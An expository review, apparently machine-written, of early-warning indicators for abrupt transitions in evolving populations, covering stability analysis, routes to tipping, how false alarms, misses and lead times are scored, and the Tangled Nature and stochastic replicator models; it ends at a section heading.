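# Early-warning indicators for abrupt transitions in evolving populations: false alarms, missed transitions and lead times

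## What is an abrupt transition in an evolving population, and what could warn of one?

Evolving populations often change unevenly. A mix of types can persist almost unaltered for a long time and then give way to a different mix within a few generations. A type here is a class of identical individuals, such as a genotype, a species or a strategy. The switch from one lasting mix to another, or to collapse, is an abrupt transition. The palaeontologists Eldredge and Gould described a similar pattern in fossils, which they called punctuated equilibrium, where a species typically lasts for millions of years without major change and then another abruptly takes its place (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2020, *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations*). Ecologists and physicists have proposed early-warning indicators, which are quantities that an observer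 can compute while the mix is still nearly constant and that should change before the transition begins.

Piovani, Grujić and Jensen (2015), in *Transitions in systems with High-Dimensional Stochastic Complex Dynamics*, follow one transition in the Tangled Nature model, a computer simulation in which individuals reproduce, mutate and die, and their chance of reproducing depends on which others are present. Their version allows 256 possible types. At first the mix of occupied types is stable, and its distance from its own recent average varies within a narrow range. Then a mutation produces a previously absent type, which multiplies quickly. The distance from the old average rises above any value from the stable period, and the old mix disappears.

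No outside event caused this, since the simulation's environment stayed the same throughout. Jensen (2018), in *Tangled Nature*, stresses that each individual faces the same constant chance of removal in every generation, so the pace of individual life stays steady even when the community changes abruptly. He calls the quiet stretches metastable; the Tangled Nature papers also call them qESS, for quasi-evolutionarily stable strategy. Their lengths approximately follow a power law, which has no typical value, so the age of a metastable state is a poor guide to when it will end.

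### Small deviations and what becomes of them

The state of a population is a list of numbers, one for each type, giving how many individuals belong to it. In a metastable state the list hovers around some average, and at any moment there is a small deviation from that average: a few too many of one type, a few too few of another. Some deviations fade and others grow. For small ones the arithmetic is simple, because the rate at which a deviation changes is, to a good approximation, a fixed table of numbers multiplied by the deviation itself:

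d(δn)/dt = M δn

Here δn is the deviation and M is the stability matrix, or Jacobian. The entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how much one extra individual of type *j* speeds up or slows the growth of type *i*.

Most deviations change shape as they develop, since a surplus of one type helps some others and harms the rest. Certain combinations keep their proportions and only grow or shrink, by a factor e^(λt) after time *t*. These combinations are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and λ is the eigenvalue of each. If an eigenvalue is complex, the deviation also oscillates, and only the real part determines whether it grows. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the population recovers from any small disturbance and the state is an attractor. If some real parts are negative and others positive, the state is a saddle, where deviations shrink along some directions but grow along at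 least one.

Bakhtin and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to do by hand. The population has constant size, and type *i* reproduces at a fixed rate f_i. Its share x_i obeys dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄), where f̄ is the population's average rate. If everyone belongs to one resident type *k*, the eigenvalue for replacing some residents with type *i* is f_i − f_k, the newcomer's rate minus the resident's. As an invented example, suppose the resident reproduces at rate 1, a poor mutant at 0.8 and a good one at 1.5. The poor mutant's eigenvalue is −0.2, so it dwindles, while the good one's is +0.5, so it can spread. In a population of 10,000, a single good mutant that avoids dying out by chance early on needs about nine units of time, roughly nine generations of the resident, to reach one per cent of the population, and about eighteen more to reach 99 per cent.

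A beneficial mutant's positive eigenvalue has no effect until the mutant exists, because any growth rate times zero individuals is zero. A population can therefore stay at a saddle for a long time and look stable. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that large populations with rare mutations spend most of their time at saddles. When a successful mutant arrives, it takes over quickly, in a time proportional to the logarithm of the population size.

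Whether such a state is an attractor or a saddle depends on which types the matrix includes. In this example, the resident state is an attractor if the matrix includes only the present types, but a saddle if it also includes the types that a mutation could produce. Piovani and colleagues found the same in the Tangled Nature model, where the matrix of well-occupied types has only negative eigenvalues during a quiet period and can gain a positive one when a new, growing type is added. This causes much of the difficulty of forecasting, because an observer can measure only the types already present.

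Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, also argue that saddles should be common, treating the signs of the eigenvalues as random. If each eigenvalue has a 90 per cent probability of being negative, a state with 50 variables is an attractor only about once in 200 times, and almost all the others are saddles. The assumption is crude, since communities that have come through selection are hardly random. Jensen reports that in the Tangled Nature model, interactions among surviving types become more mutually beneficial and quiet periods lengthen. Still, the argument is a reason not to infer an attractor just because a population has been quiet.

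### Four routes to a sudden shift

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides sudden shifts in climate models into three classes: loss of stability, noise, and change that is too fast to follow. Kuehn and colleagues study a fourth, escape from a saddle. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) lists seven mechanisms, with separate entries for single large shocks and for systems that cycle. For evolving populations, the four classes above are enough to explain why an indicator can work well in one setting and fail in another.

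A slowly changing environment can make a population's current state unstable. For example, a fish stock under gradually rising harvest has a stable level and, somewhere below it, a border past which it would not recover. As fishing intensifies, the two move closer together. When they meet, at a point called a bifurcation, the stable level disappears and the stock collapses. The 2009 review *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, illustrates the approach to a bifurcation with the equation dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), where *a* is the stable level, *b* the border and *c* a positive constant. The eigenvalue at the stable level is −c(b − a), so the recovery rate shrinks in proportion to the distance between the stable level and the border, and reaches zero when they meet. This effect is called critical slowing down. As the population nears the bifurcation,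 it takes longer to recover from a small disturbance, and its natural fluctuations tend to become larger and last longer. In models the effect typically begins far from the bifurcation, which makes this the most promising kind of abrupt transition to forecast.

Ashwin and colleagues, following Thompson and Sieber, note that the signal can be read from a time series only if the environment drifts much more slowly than the system's slowest recovery, and if that recovery is much slower than all the others. They see no prior reason to expect a given system to meet these conditions.

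Chance can also carry a population out of a state that remains stable. Births, deaths and mutations are random, and occasionally a run of them pushes the population over the barrier between two states. For weak noise, Hastings and colleagues give the average waiting time τ as log τ ~ 2ΔΦ/σ², where ΔΦ is the height of the lowest barrier and σ the strength of the noise. The wait is therefore extremely sensitive to both. If it averages a thousand generations, halving σ² raises it to roughly a million. With enough knowledge one could estimate the height of the barrier, and so the odds of an escape over a given period. The moment of escape is much harder to predict, because the decisive run of events looks like any other fluctuation until it is nearly over.

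Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, therefore expect little early warning of purely noise-driven shifts. There are partial exceptions. A strongly disturbed system may flicker, briefly visiting the other state before moving there for good. If the environment is also lowering the barrier, slowing down may show that an escape is becoming more likely. An indicator based on growth along unstable directions cannot detect a noise-driven shift, because the population leaves along a direction that the matrix marks as stable. Cairoli, Piovani and Jensen (2014), in *Forecasting transitions in systems with high dimensional stochastic complex dynamics*, attribute the transitions that their indicator missed to this.

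The Tangled Nature run described earlier is an example of a transition in which a rare disturbance starts growth along an unstable direction. Kuehn and colleagues use the example of a pathogen arriving in an unprepared population. The disease-free state looks healthy by any ordinary measure. It recovers from other small disturbances at the usual speed, even the day before the pathogen arrives, so a test for slowing down detects nothing. Even after the pathogen arrives, the infection can stay very rare for a long time, in small subpopulations or in animal carriers, before it breaks out.

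In such a case, an observer who doesn't know the interactions can see nothing before the disturbance, and Kuehn and colleagues state that the trigger is inherently unpredictable. Afterwards the population departs exponentially, so the logarithm of the distance it has moved rises along a straight line whose slope is the unstable eigenvalue. In a two-variable test with a little noise, Kuehn and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.51 and 0.57 where the true value was 0.5. The warning has to come between the trigger and the point where growth becomes too fast to stop.

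A mutant can also fail during that interval. In the model of Bakhtin and colleagues, even the fittest mutant can die out by chance while it has only a few individuals, but once it passes a modest share of the population it is almost certain to take over. An alarm raised when the first mutant appears would be early but often wrong, while one raised once it passes that share would be reliable but leave less time. Someone who knows how the types interact could list the dangerous new types in advance and watch for them, because the unstable directions exist before the population has moved along them. This is the idea behind the overlap indicator *Q* of Cairoli and colleagues.

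Finally, the environment may change faster than the population can follow. The stable state continues to exist, but it moves, and the population trails behind it. In the linear model that Ashwin and colleagues start with, if the state moves at speed *r* and the population closes the gap at rate *m*, the population settles at a distance *r/m* behind. It stops following the state if that distance exceeds the range over which the state attracts it. This model overestimates the tolerable speed because the attraction weakens with distance in real systems. In their first worked example, the estimate is four times too high.

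The critical speed can be surprisingly low. *When very slow is too fast* (2019) models quickly growing prey and slowly reproducing predators in an environment whose capacity to support prey declines. The prey can crash from over-consumption even when that decline is much slower than the animals' own dynamics, and large, inefficient predator populations are most at risk. The model's populations respond only by changing in number, whereas real ones may also adapt genetically over the same period, which could alter the outcome. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) finds that a species can track its favourable habitat as it shifts, but collapses if the shift exceeds a critical rate.

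Researchers seem to disagree about whether anything warns of such a collapse. According to *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), linear stability analysis cannot detect it, while Dakos and colleagues say early warnings could appear. An example from Ashwin and colleagues suggests how both can be right. Their equation is dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where the parameter λ increases at a steady speed *r* and μ is a positive constant. If the environment is frozen at any instant, the recovery rate is 2√μ whatever the value of *r*, so the usual analysis shows no danger. If the population is instead measured relative to the moving equilibrium, the recovery rate is 2√(μ − r), which falls to zero as *r* approaches the critical speed μ. To see this slowing down, an observer has to know that the equilibrium is moving and correct for it. If the environment changes irregularly, there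 may be no such simple correction.

Hastings and colleagues expect any real shift to have features of several routes. Dakos and colleagues think the usual case is a system that drifts towards a bifurcation, with noise triggering the shift before it gets there. A steady recovery rate is good evidence against an approaching bifurcation, but almost no evidence about whether the next mutant will cause a shift.

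### Two lines of research

The more widely used indicators derive from a 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer and colleagues. It connected work on lakes, climate, epileptic seizures and financial markets through the mathematical fact that any continuous model slows down as it approaches a fold, the bifurcation in the fishing example. This was attractive because an observer would need only a good record of a system's fluctuations, not a model of that particular system. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues were more guarded in *Anticipating critical transitions* (2012). They wrote that slowing down is neither a universal signal of abrupt shifts nor specific to them, since a drop in temperature can also slow a system, and that transitions in highly stochastic systems will typically happen far from any bifurcation.

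Jensen's group at Imperial College London approached the problem through evolution. In 2002, Jensen and his co-workers introduced the Tangled Nature model to study how long calms and sudden upheavals arise from steady birth, mutation and death. Cairoli and colleagues tried to forecast those upheavals in 2014. In a follow-up a year later, Piovani and colleagues distinguished their problem from Scheffer's. Scheffer's methods suit systems that a few collective variables describe well and that an external parameter pushes towards a threshold. In the systems Piovani and colleagues studied, random events among individuals trigger the change, and types that did not exist before keep appearing.

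The two approaches need very different information. A slowing-down indicator can be calculated from a single time series, such as the yearly size of a stock. The stability matrix in the Tangled Nature work requires the strength of every interaction between types, including types that have not yet arisen by mutation. Jensen thinks one might estimate the interactions among existing types when they are few, but sees no easy way to do so for future mutants, so the model assigns the strengths at random. The researchers know all the strengths in their simulation because they generated them, but a field ecologist would not.

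## How are false alarms, missed transitions and lead time measured?

An indicator produces a number for each generation. That number becomes a forecast, which can be right or wrong, only when someone adds an alarm rule such as "raise an alarm whenever the indicator exceeds 2", where 2 is the alarm threshold. For example, Kuehn and colleagues propose an estimated growth rate as a warning sign for saddles, but an observer still has to decide how large that rate must be to count as an alarm.

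An alarm rule has four possible outcomes. An alarm with a transition after it is a hit, and an alarm that no transition follows is a false alarm. A transition without a prior alarm is a miss, and a quiet stretch without an alarm is a correct silence. Three ratios summarise the counts:

detection rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

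Many papers use the medical terms sensitivity and specificity. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021) defines sensitivity as the detection rate in series that go through a transition, and specificity as the share of transition-free series in which the method detects nothing. Specificity is therefore one minus the false-alarm rate.

Someone who receives an alarm needs to know the precision, which is the probability that a transition is coming. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* that most theoretical work focuses on the detection rate, while practical decisions depend on the precision. The two rates can differ greatly.

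### What the false-alarm rate is a share of

Hits and misses are easy to count because each transition is a single event, but correct silences are harder to count. A metastable state that lasts 1,000 generations without an alarm could count as one correct silence or as a thousand, and the false-alarm rate depends on which count is used.

Suppose a simulation passes through 100 metastable states of 1,000 generations each, and an alarm rule catches 80 of the 100 transitions that end them. If the rule has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per quiet generation, it raises about 1,000 false alarms over roughly 100,000 quiet generations. Its precision is therefore 80/1,080, or about 7 per cent. A second rule also catches 80 transitions, but raises one false alarm in each of 20 metastable states and none in the others. Its false-alarm rate is 20 per cent per state, a larger figure than the first rule's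 1 per cent per generation, yet its precision is 80/100, or 80 per cent.

| | 1,000 false alarms | 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per quiet generation | 1% | 0.02% |
| Metastable states with a false alarm | nearly all, if the alarms are scattered at random | 20% |
| False alarms as a share of all alarms | 93% | 20% |
| Precision | 7% | 80% |

A reader who compared the 1 per cent in one paper with the 20 per cent in another would pick the wrong rule. Some authors also use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus the precision.

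Alarms also tend to come in runs, because an indicator that crosses its threshold often stays above it for a while. If the 1,000 false alarms came in runs of ten generations and each run counted as one alarm, the same indicator would have 100 false alarms and its precision would rise to 44 per cent.

Many studies use a different unit, the simulated series that never tips, so the false-alarm rate depends on the length of the series. If a rule has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each generation, a series of 100 generations has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. A series of 1,000 generations is almost certain to contain one.

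Precision also depends on how common transitions are. Proverbio and colleagues make this point with Bayes' theorem, which in the terms used here reads

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of cases in which a transition really follows. Take a rule with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In a test on 100 series that tip and 100 that don't, π is one half and the precision is 94 per cent. In the field, if only one case in a hundred leads to a transition, the precision of the same rule is 14 per cent. A balanced test set is a sensible way to estimate *d* and *f*, but its precision does not carry over to a setting where transitions are rare.

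### Why a forecast needs a deadline

In the Tangled Nature model every metastable state eventually ends, so without a deadline every alarm would turn out to be correct and every rule would have perfect precision. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that a prediction without a time limit is not testable. A testable forecast needs a horizon, the number of generations within which the transition must begin for the alarm to count as correct.

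The choice of horizon can make a useless rule look good. A rule could ignore the population and raise an alarm at random, with a 1 per cent chance in each generation. With a horizon of 50 generations, it would detect about 40 per cent of transitions, because that is its chance of raising at least one alarm in the 50 generations before a transition. With a horizon of 160 generations, it would detect 80 per cent, as many as the rules in the example above. A rule with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per generation might therefore predict transitions or do no better than chance, depending on the horizon.

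Analysts have to fix the horizon before seeing the results, because they could otherwise lengthen it until enough alarms counted as hits. The horizon also has to suit its purpose, since ten generations is too short for someone whose response takes thirty.

Lead time is the gap between the alarm and the start of the transition, so measuring it requires a definition of when the transition starts. Southall and colleagues measure up to the bifurcation, but a transition that a mutant sets off in a constant environment involves no bifurcation, so the scorer has to choose another starting point. For example, the good mutant from the previous section reproduces at rate 1.5 among residents that reproduce at rate 1. If an alarm sounds when the mutant makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, the lead time is under five generations when the transition is defined as starting at 1 per cent, and almost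 fourteen when it is defined as starting at 50 per cent.

Sometimes the end point of the lead time is unknown. Proverbio and colleagues studied honeybee colonies whose exact collapse dates nobody had recorded, so they could compare their warnings only with an abrupt change in hive temperature. That change also occurred in colonies that survived, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about lead times.

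Only hits have a lead time. A rule that detects only the slowest transitions can therefore have a long average lead time and still miss most transitions, so the average means little without the detection rate. Du Plessis and colleagues add that only part of the lead time is usable, because people need time to decide what to do and the action takes time to work.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering an indicator's threshold catches more transitions but also raises more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) reports that, in its tests, a threshold of one standard deviation produced false positives more than half the time, while two standard deviations cut them to about 10 per cent.

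A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between detections and false alarms by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. An indicator that carries no information gives a diagonal line, because the two rates are equal at every threshold. A perfect indicator gives a curve that passes through the top left corner, where the detection rate is 100 per cent and the false-alarm rate is zero. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect indicator. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a transition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one.

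Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, show how to plot an indicator's detection rate against its false-alarm rate when there is only one record. They fit two models to the record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a bifurcation. They then simulate 500 series from each model and calculate the indicator for all 1,000. For each threshold, the simulations approaching a bifurcation give the detection rate and the stable ones give the false-alarm rate. The resulting curve is a best case because the method assumes that one of the two models is roughly right.

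One test used a simulated population driven towards collapse. It compared rising variance with an indicator that measures how much better a model of an approaching bifurcation fits the data than a stable model does. With false alarms held to 5 per cent of stable series, rising variance detected 25 per cent of the deteriorating series and the model-based indicator detected 61 per cent. At 90 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate was 49 per cent for rising variance and 55 per cent for the model-based indicator. The two ROC curves cross, so the better indicator depends on how many false alarms the user will accept, which a single AUC figure does not show.

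Du Plessis and colleagues describe a common way to pick one point on the curve, which is to take the threshold closest to the top left corner. This gives a percentage point of missed transitions about the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, regardless of what each costs or how often each kind of case arises. The average cost per case is

π(1 − d)M + (1 − π)fF

where *M* is the cost of a missed transition and *F* that of a false alarm. If one case in a hundred leads to a transition, the two kinds of percentage point cost the same only when a miss is 99 times as expensive as a false alarm. For a cheaper miss the threshold should be higher, and for a costlier one lower.

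The same reasoning shows when an alarm is worth acting on. In the example with 1,000 false alarms, someone who responds to every alarm makes 1,080 responses and averts at most 80 losses. That is worthwhile only if a loss costs more than 13.5 times as much as a response. With 20 false alarms, the threshold falls to 1.25 times. Du Plessis and colleagues note that if a protective measure costs nothing, people should take it and no warning system is needed. Too many false alarms can also make people stop believing the system, an effect this calculation leaves out.

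Boettiger and Hastings object to the usual statistical convention of capping false alarms at 5 per cent and accepting whatever rate of misses results. In their view, this treats a false alarm as worse than an unforeseen catastrophe. Their criticism is fair when a collapse is irreversible, but capping misses and accepting whatever rate of false alarms results would be no better as a default. If a population goes through a transition every thousand generations and recovers each time, constant false alarms could easily be a bigger nuisance than missed transitions.

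Du Plessis and colleagues also recommend informedness, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for guesswork and one for a perfect rule. They prefer it to accuracy, the share of all cases that a rule classifies correctly, because informedness does not depend on the proportion of tipping and non-tipping cases in the test. They describe AUC as sensitive to that proportion, but AUC should not shift systematically with it either, since the detection rate is a share of tipping cases only and the false-alarm rate is a share of non-tipping cases only. Precision does change with the proportion, but neither informedness nor AUC includes it. The rule with 1,000 false alarms has an informedness of 0.79 if its false-alarm rate is calculated per generation, and the rule with 20 has an informedness of 0.60 if its rate is calculated per state.

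When users differ in how much a false alarm or a missed transition would harm them, a forecaster can publish a probability and let each user choose a threshold for acting. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the transition came and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If transitions occur in 5 per cent of windows, a forecaster who always says 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0475 without observing the population, so a useful indicator must score below that benchmark.

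### Control runs and the prosecutor's fallacy

Measuring false alarms requires cases with no transition, such as control runs, because warning signals also appear in systems that aren't approaching one. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show these signals despite having no critical transition.

Chance alone can also produce a convincing trend. Researchers often measure trends with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if an indicator rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and close to 0 if it has no trend. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable system in which the autocorrelation, a measure of how closely each value resembles the one before, had a τ of 0.7. The standard significance test does not prevent such false alarms because it assumes independent values, whereas analysts usually calculate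 the indicator over a sliding window, and neighbouring windows share most of their data. With a long enough record, the test will give a significant result whether or not a transition is near.

Proverbio and colleagues compared temperature records from five honeybee colonies that collapsed and five that survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose over time in the collapsing hives, but the surviving hives showed similar trends. Without the survivors as controls, the rises could easily have passed for successful warnings, and no AUC could have been calculated. For variance in the daily data the AUC was 0.32, which means that the trend was usually stronger in the survivors, although ten hives are too few for a precise estimate.

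Because all metastable states in the Tangled Nature model end, the natural control is a stretch of a quiet period with no transition within the forecast horizon, rather than a run that never goes through a transition. A long simulation supplies many of these stretches, which is an advantage over most field data.

Historical studies usually lack controls because researchers choose cases that ended in a collapse. This can lead researchers to mistake the chance of a signal given a collapse for the chance of a collapse given a signal. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) named this error after the courtroom mistake of treating the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

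Studying only systems that collapsed leaves the false-alarm rate unknown and can also create a misleading warning signal. A population that leaves a stable state by chance has to make an unusually long excursion in one direction. During that excursion, successive values are close together, which raises autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises variance. Critical slowing down would cause the same two changes, but here the population's ability to recover has not weakened.

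To test this, they simulated a population in which individuals are born and die at random, at rates that depend on the population's size. All parameters stayed constant, so the population never moved closer to a bifurcation. They selected the 266 runs from a large set that collapsed purely by chance, calculated Kendall's τ for the indicators before each collapse, and compared the results with those from runs of the same model not selected for collapse. Rising trends were more common in the 266 collapsed runs. An analyst who saw only those runs would conclude that the population had been losing stability.

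These signals did precede real collapses, so they were correct warnings in a sense, but most excursions turn back. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, point out that any large deviation raises the variance, whether or not it ends in a transition. Someone who watched the same population from the start would therefore see many such signals and few collapses.

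*prosecutors fallacy*, a post in an online research notebook (Boettiger 2012), traces the idea to a remark that well-known climate transitions in historical records might be chance events. The simulation shows that a rising indicator before a known collapse is weak evidence of an approaching bifurcation unless the analyst can rule out this kind of selection. It does not show that those climate transitions were chance events. Experiments with replicates avoid the problem because the researcher chooses the populations before anyone knows which will collapse. A likelihood comparison between models, like the one described above, was less prone to the error than trends in variance or autocorrelation.

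### Fitting past transitions and predicting new ones

Even with good controls, a rule that is accurate on past transitions can fail on the next one. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that an analyst who already knows when a transition happened can try different variables, filters and thresholds until some combination gives a clear signal. The same combination may then raise false alarms or miss transitions when used for prediction.

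Their own test uses only data from before the moment of prediction. They estimate the population's or system's recovery rate at successive times and fit a straight line to its square, because near a fold the square falls steadily to zero if the environment changes at a constant rate. They extend the line to the end of the forecast horizon and predict a transition if it is below a threshold by then. They scored the method on 1,000 simulations, in about half of which the changing environment crossed the bifurcation. For each combination of prediction time and horizon, they took the first 100 runs that tipped within the horizon and the first 100 that did not, and drew an ROC curve.

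The predictions were good shortly before the transition and over short horizons. Skill fell quickly for predictions made earlier or further ahead, even though the simulated system was an idealised case that suited the method. In other simulations, the environment moved towards the bifurcation but turned back just before reaching it. The method correctly detected that recovery was slowing, extended the trend and predicted a transition that did not happen. It fitted the past data well, and the error came entirely from assuming that the trend would continue.

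Forecasts can lose all skill when one system drives another. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system whose transition briefly pushes a faster one towards its threshold. Before the slow system began to tip, their forecasts of which fast systems would follow were no better than guesses. The spread of one mutant in a community might similarly open the way for another, but their model does not include evolution.

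The best threshold in these tests also changed with the prediction time, the horizon and the set of simulations. A threshold tuned and scored on the same runs will tend to look better than it is. A fair test of an indicator for evolutionary transitions sets the threshold and horizon on some simulated histories and counts the errors on others. Preferably, some of those others have different interaction strengths or mutation rates, because a field biologist has only one history and cannot know in advance which set of simulations it resembles.

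## How does the overlap indicator work?

The overlap indicator Q measures how far a population has moved in a direction that would carry it away from its current state. Cairoli and colleagues developed it on the Tangled Nature model. Piovani and colleagues extended it to a stochastic replicator model, in which strategies compete for shares of a population.

### The Tangled Nature model

An individual in the Tangled Nature model is a string of *L* genes, each with the value +1 or −1. Individuals with the same string belong to the same type. Eight genes allow 2⁸ = 256 types, and 20 genes allow just over a million. The string identifies the type and determines which other types are one mutation away, but it encodes no traits. Marchetti and Jensen (2025), in *Directionality measures in evolutionary ecological networks*, acknowledge that it only crudely resembles a genome.

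How well a type does depends on its interactions with other types. Before a run, the program gives each ordered pair of types a fixed random number J(a, b), which measures how much type *b* helps or harms type *a*. J(a, b) and J(b, a) are independent, so two types may help each other, harm each other, or relate as predator and prey. Members of the same type don't affect each other, so no type can prosper alone.

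The program combines these numbers into a weight function for each type:

H(a) = (k/N) Σ_b J(a, b) n(b) − μN

Here n(b) is the number of individuals of type *b*, and N is the total population. The sum divided by N is the average effect that the individuals present have on *a*, and *k* scales it. The term μN represents competition for shared resources, which affects all types equally. A larger μ means a harsher environment.

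The probability that an individual reproduces when its turn comes is

p_off = e^H / (1 + e^H)

The probability of reproduction is one half when H is zero and approaches 0 or 1 as H becomes very negative or very positive. Suppose k = 40 and μ = 0.007, as in Diaz-Ruelas, Jensen and colleagues (2016), *Tangent map intermittency as an approximate analysis of intermittency*, and the population is 1,000, a number invented for this example. A type whose average interaction is 0.2 then has H = 40 × 0.2 − 0.007 × 1,000 = 1 and reproduces 73 per cent of the time. At an average interaction of 0.15, H is −1 and the type reproduces 27 per cent of the time, so modest differences in J make large differences in reproduction.

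One time step consists of a killing attempt and a reproduction attempt. The program picks an individual at random and removes it with probability p_kill, which is the same for every type. It then picks another at random, and this one reproduces with probability p_off. Two copies replace the parent, and each gene in each copy flips its sign with probability p_mut.

A generation is N/p_kill time steps, the average time it takes to kill as many individuals as are alive. With 1,000 individuals and p_kill = 0.4, a generation lasts 2,500 steps, and each individual gets an average of 2.5 turns to reproduce in that time.

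The model alternates between quiet periods and upheavals only if interactions are both strong and varied. Marchetti and Jensen report no alternation when interactions are weak. In *Aging and species abundance in the Tangled Nature model of biological evolution*, Hall, Christensen and colleagues (2002) found that if every pair of types interacts with the same strength, the population spreads out over the possible types and no distinct species form.

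During a quiet period, the population has a core of a few well-populated types that support one another. Around this core is a cloud of rare mutants, which the core types keep producing and most of which soon disappear.

### What a quiet period requires, and a doubtful parameter

A core type has to replace its losses. When one of its members reproduces, the type gains one individual if neither copy mutates, stays level if one does, and loses one if both do. The average gain is 2p₀ − 1, where p₀ = (1 − p_mut)^L is the probability that a copy has no mutation. Hall and colleagues neglect the few individuals that arrive by mutation from other types, and conclude that a type holds steady when

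p_off = p_kill / (2p₀ − 1)

Piovani and colleagues give their Tangled Nature parameters as L = 8, p_mut = 0.2, p_kill = 0.4, k = 40 and μ = 0.07. If 0.2 is a rate per gene, the share of offspring that are unmutated, p₀, is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. A type would then lose an average of 0.66 individuals each time one of its members reproduced, however fit it was, and could persist only through a constant supply of mutants from other types. To hold steady without that supply at this killing rate, a type needs at least 70 per cent of its offspring to be unmutated, which for eight genes means a mutation rate below about 4.4 per cent per gene.

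The printed figure of 0.2 is therefore probably a slip. Diaz-Ruelas and colleagues, who include Jensen and Piovani, use the same *k* and p_kill with ten genes and p_mut = 0.02. About 82 per cent of offspring are then unmutated, and a core type needs to reproduce on 63 per cent of its turns to hold steady. A rate of 0.2 per genome would also work, since it would leave 80 per cent of offspring unmutated, but Piovani and colleagues use the per-gene formula for p₀ in their equations, so a misplaced decimal point is the simpler explanation.

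The value of μ, 0.07, may contain the same slip, because Diaz-Ruelas and colleagues use 0.007. No interaction strength exceeds 1, so with k = 40 and μ = 0.07 the population could never settle above roughly 600, and in practice it would be much smaller. But Piovani and colleagues treat a transition as having begun when the population is 150 individuals away from its average, which would be a very large share of such a small population.

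Neither slip affects the logic of the method, but anyone repeating the simulations should check both values against the journal version, Piovani, Grujic and Jensen (2016), *Linear stability theory as an early warning sign for transitions*.

### The stochastic replicator model

The second model tracks shares instead of individuals. There are 256 possible strategies, and n_i is the fraction of the population that uses strategy *i*. A fixed random table J gives the payoff of each strategy against each other one. A strategy's fitness is its average payoff against the current population, h_i = Σ_j J_ij n_j, and its share grows or shrinks according to how that compares with the population's average fitness h̄:

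n_i(t+1) = n_i(t) + (h_i − h̄) n_i(t)

Mutation adds randomness to the otherwise deterministic dynamics. In each step, each strategy in use has a 20 per cent chance of passing one per cent of its share to another strategy, usually one with a nearby label. Because the payoffs are random, strategies with nearby labels are no more similar than any others. A strategy whose share falls below 0.001 goes extinct, and the program rescales the remaining shares to sum to one.

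New strategies come mostly from common ones, because a mutant starts with one per cent of its parent strategy's share and the extinction threshold is 0.001. If the parent has less than a tenth of the population, the mutant starts below the threshold and disappears unless the program lets it grow before checking for extinction.

This model also has long quiet periods and sudden changes. Piovani and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they drew payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1, or set each to 0 or 1. Quiet periods became less distinct when they drew payoffs from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values.

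Every birth, mutation and death in the Tangled Nature model is random, while the replicator model is a deterministic equation that mutations occasionally disturb. This difference in randomness affects how well any averaged description fits the models.

### Why total population size gives no warning

Jensen reports that fluctuations in the total population, N, cannot serve as a precursor of transitions in the Tangled Nature model, although N changes sharply during a transition. N would be the simplest quantity to monitor, and ecologists often have such totals for real populations.

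Part of the reason is the size of random changes in N. A steady population of 1,000 with p_kill = 0.4 has about 1,000 births and 1,000 deaths in each generation, and chance alone makes the difference between them vary by around 35. A dangerous new mutant with five members therefore can't be detected from N. By the time it is common enough to shift N by more than chance does, it has usually begun to displace the core.

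N can also change a great deal without a transition. Hall and colleagues raised μ, the killing probability, and a parameter that weakens the interactions by up to 50 per cent, in some runs permanently and in others for 100 generations. The total population changed, but the same types typically remained in place. A similar change in the mutation rate easily ended the quiet period. An alarm based on N would therefore give false alarms when conditions become harsher but the community survives, and it would miss the mutant that will destroy the community.

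Jensen argues more generally that an average over the types present cannot show the effect of a type that has only just arrived. This applies to any single total, including the biomass or vegetation cover often used in studies of slow recovery.

The distance between the current population and its recent average is more informative because it takes account of which types have changed, but it is also noisy. Cairoli and colleagues show a run in which the distance rises steeply during a quiet period and falls back without consequence. The core types had drifted from their usual numbers in a way the community could absorb. Q is meant to distinguish such harmless departures from dangerous ones of the same size.

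### From a simulated population to a stability matrix

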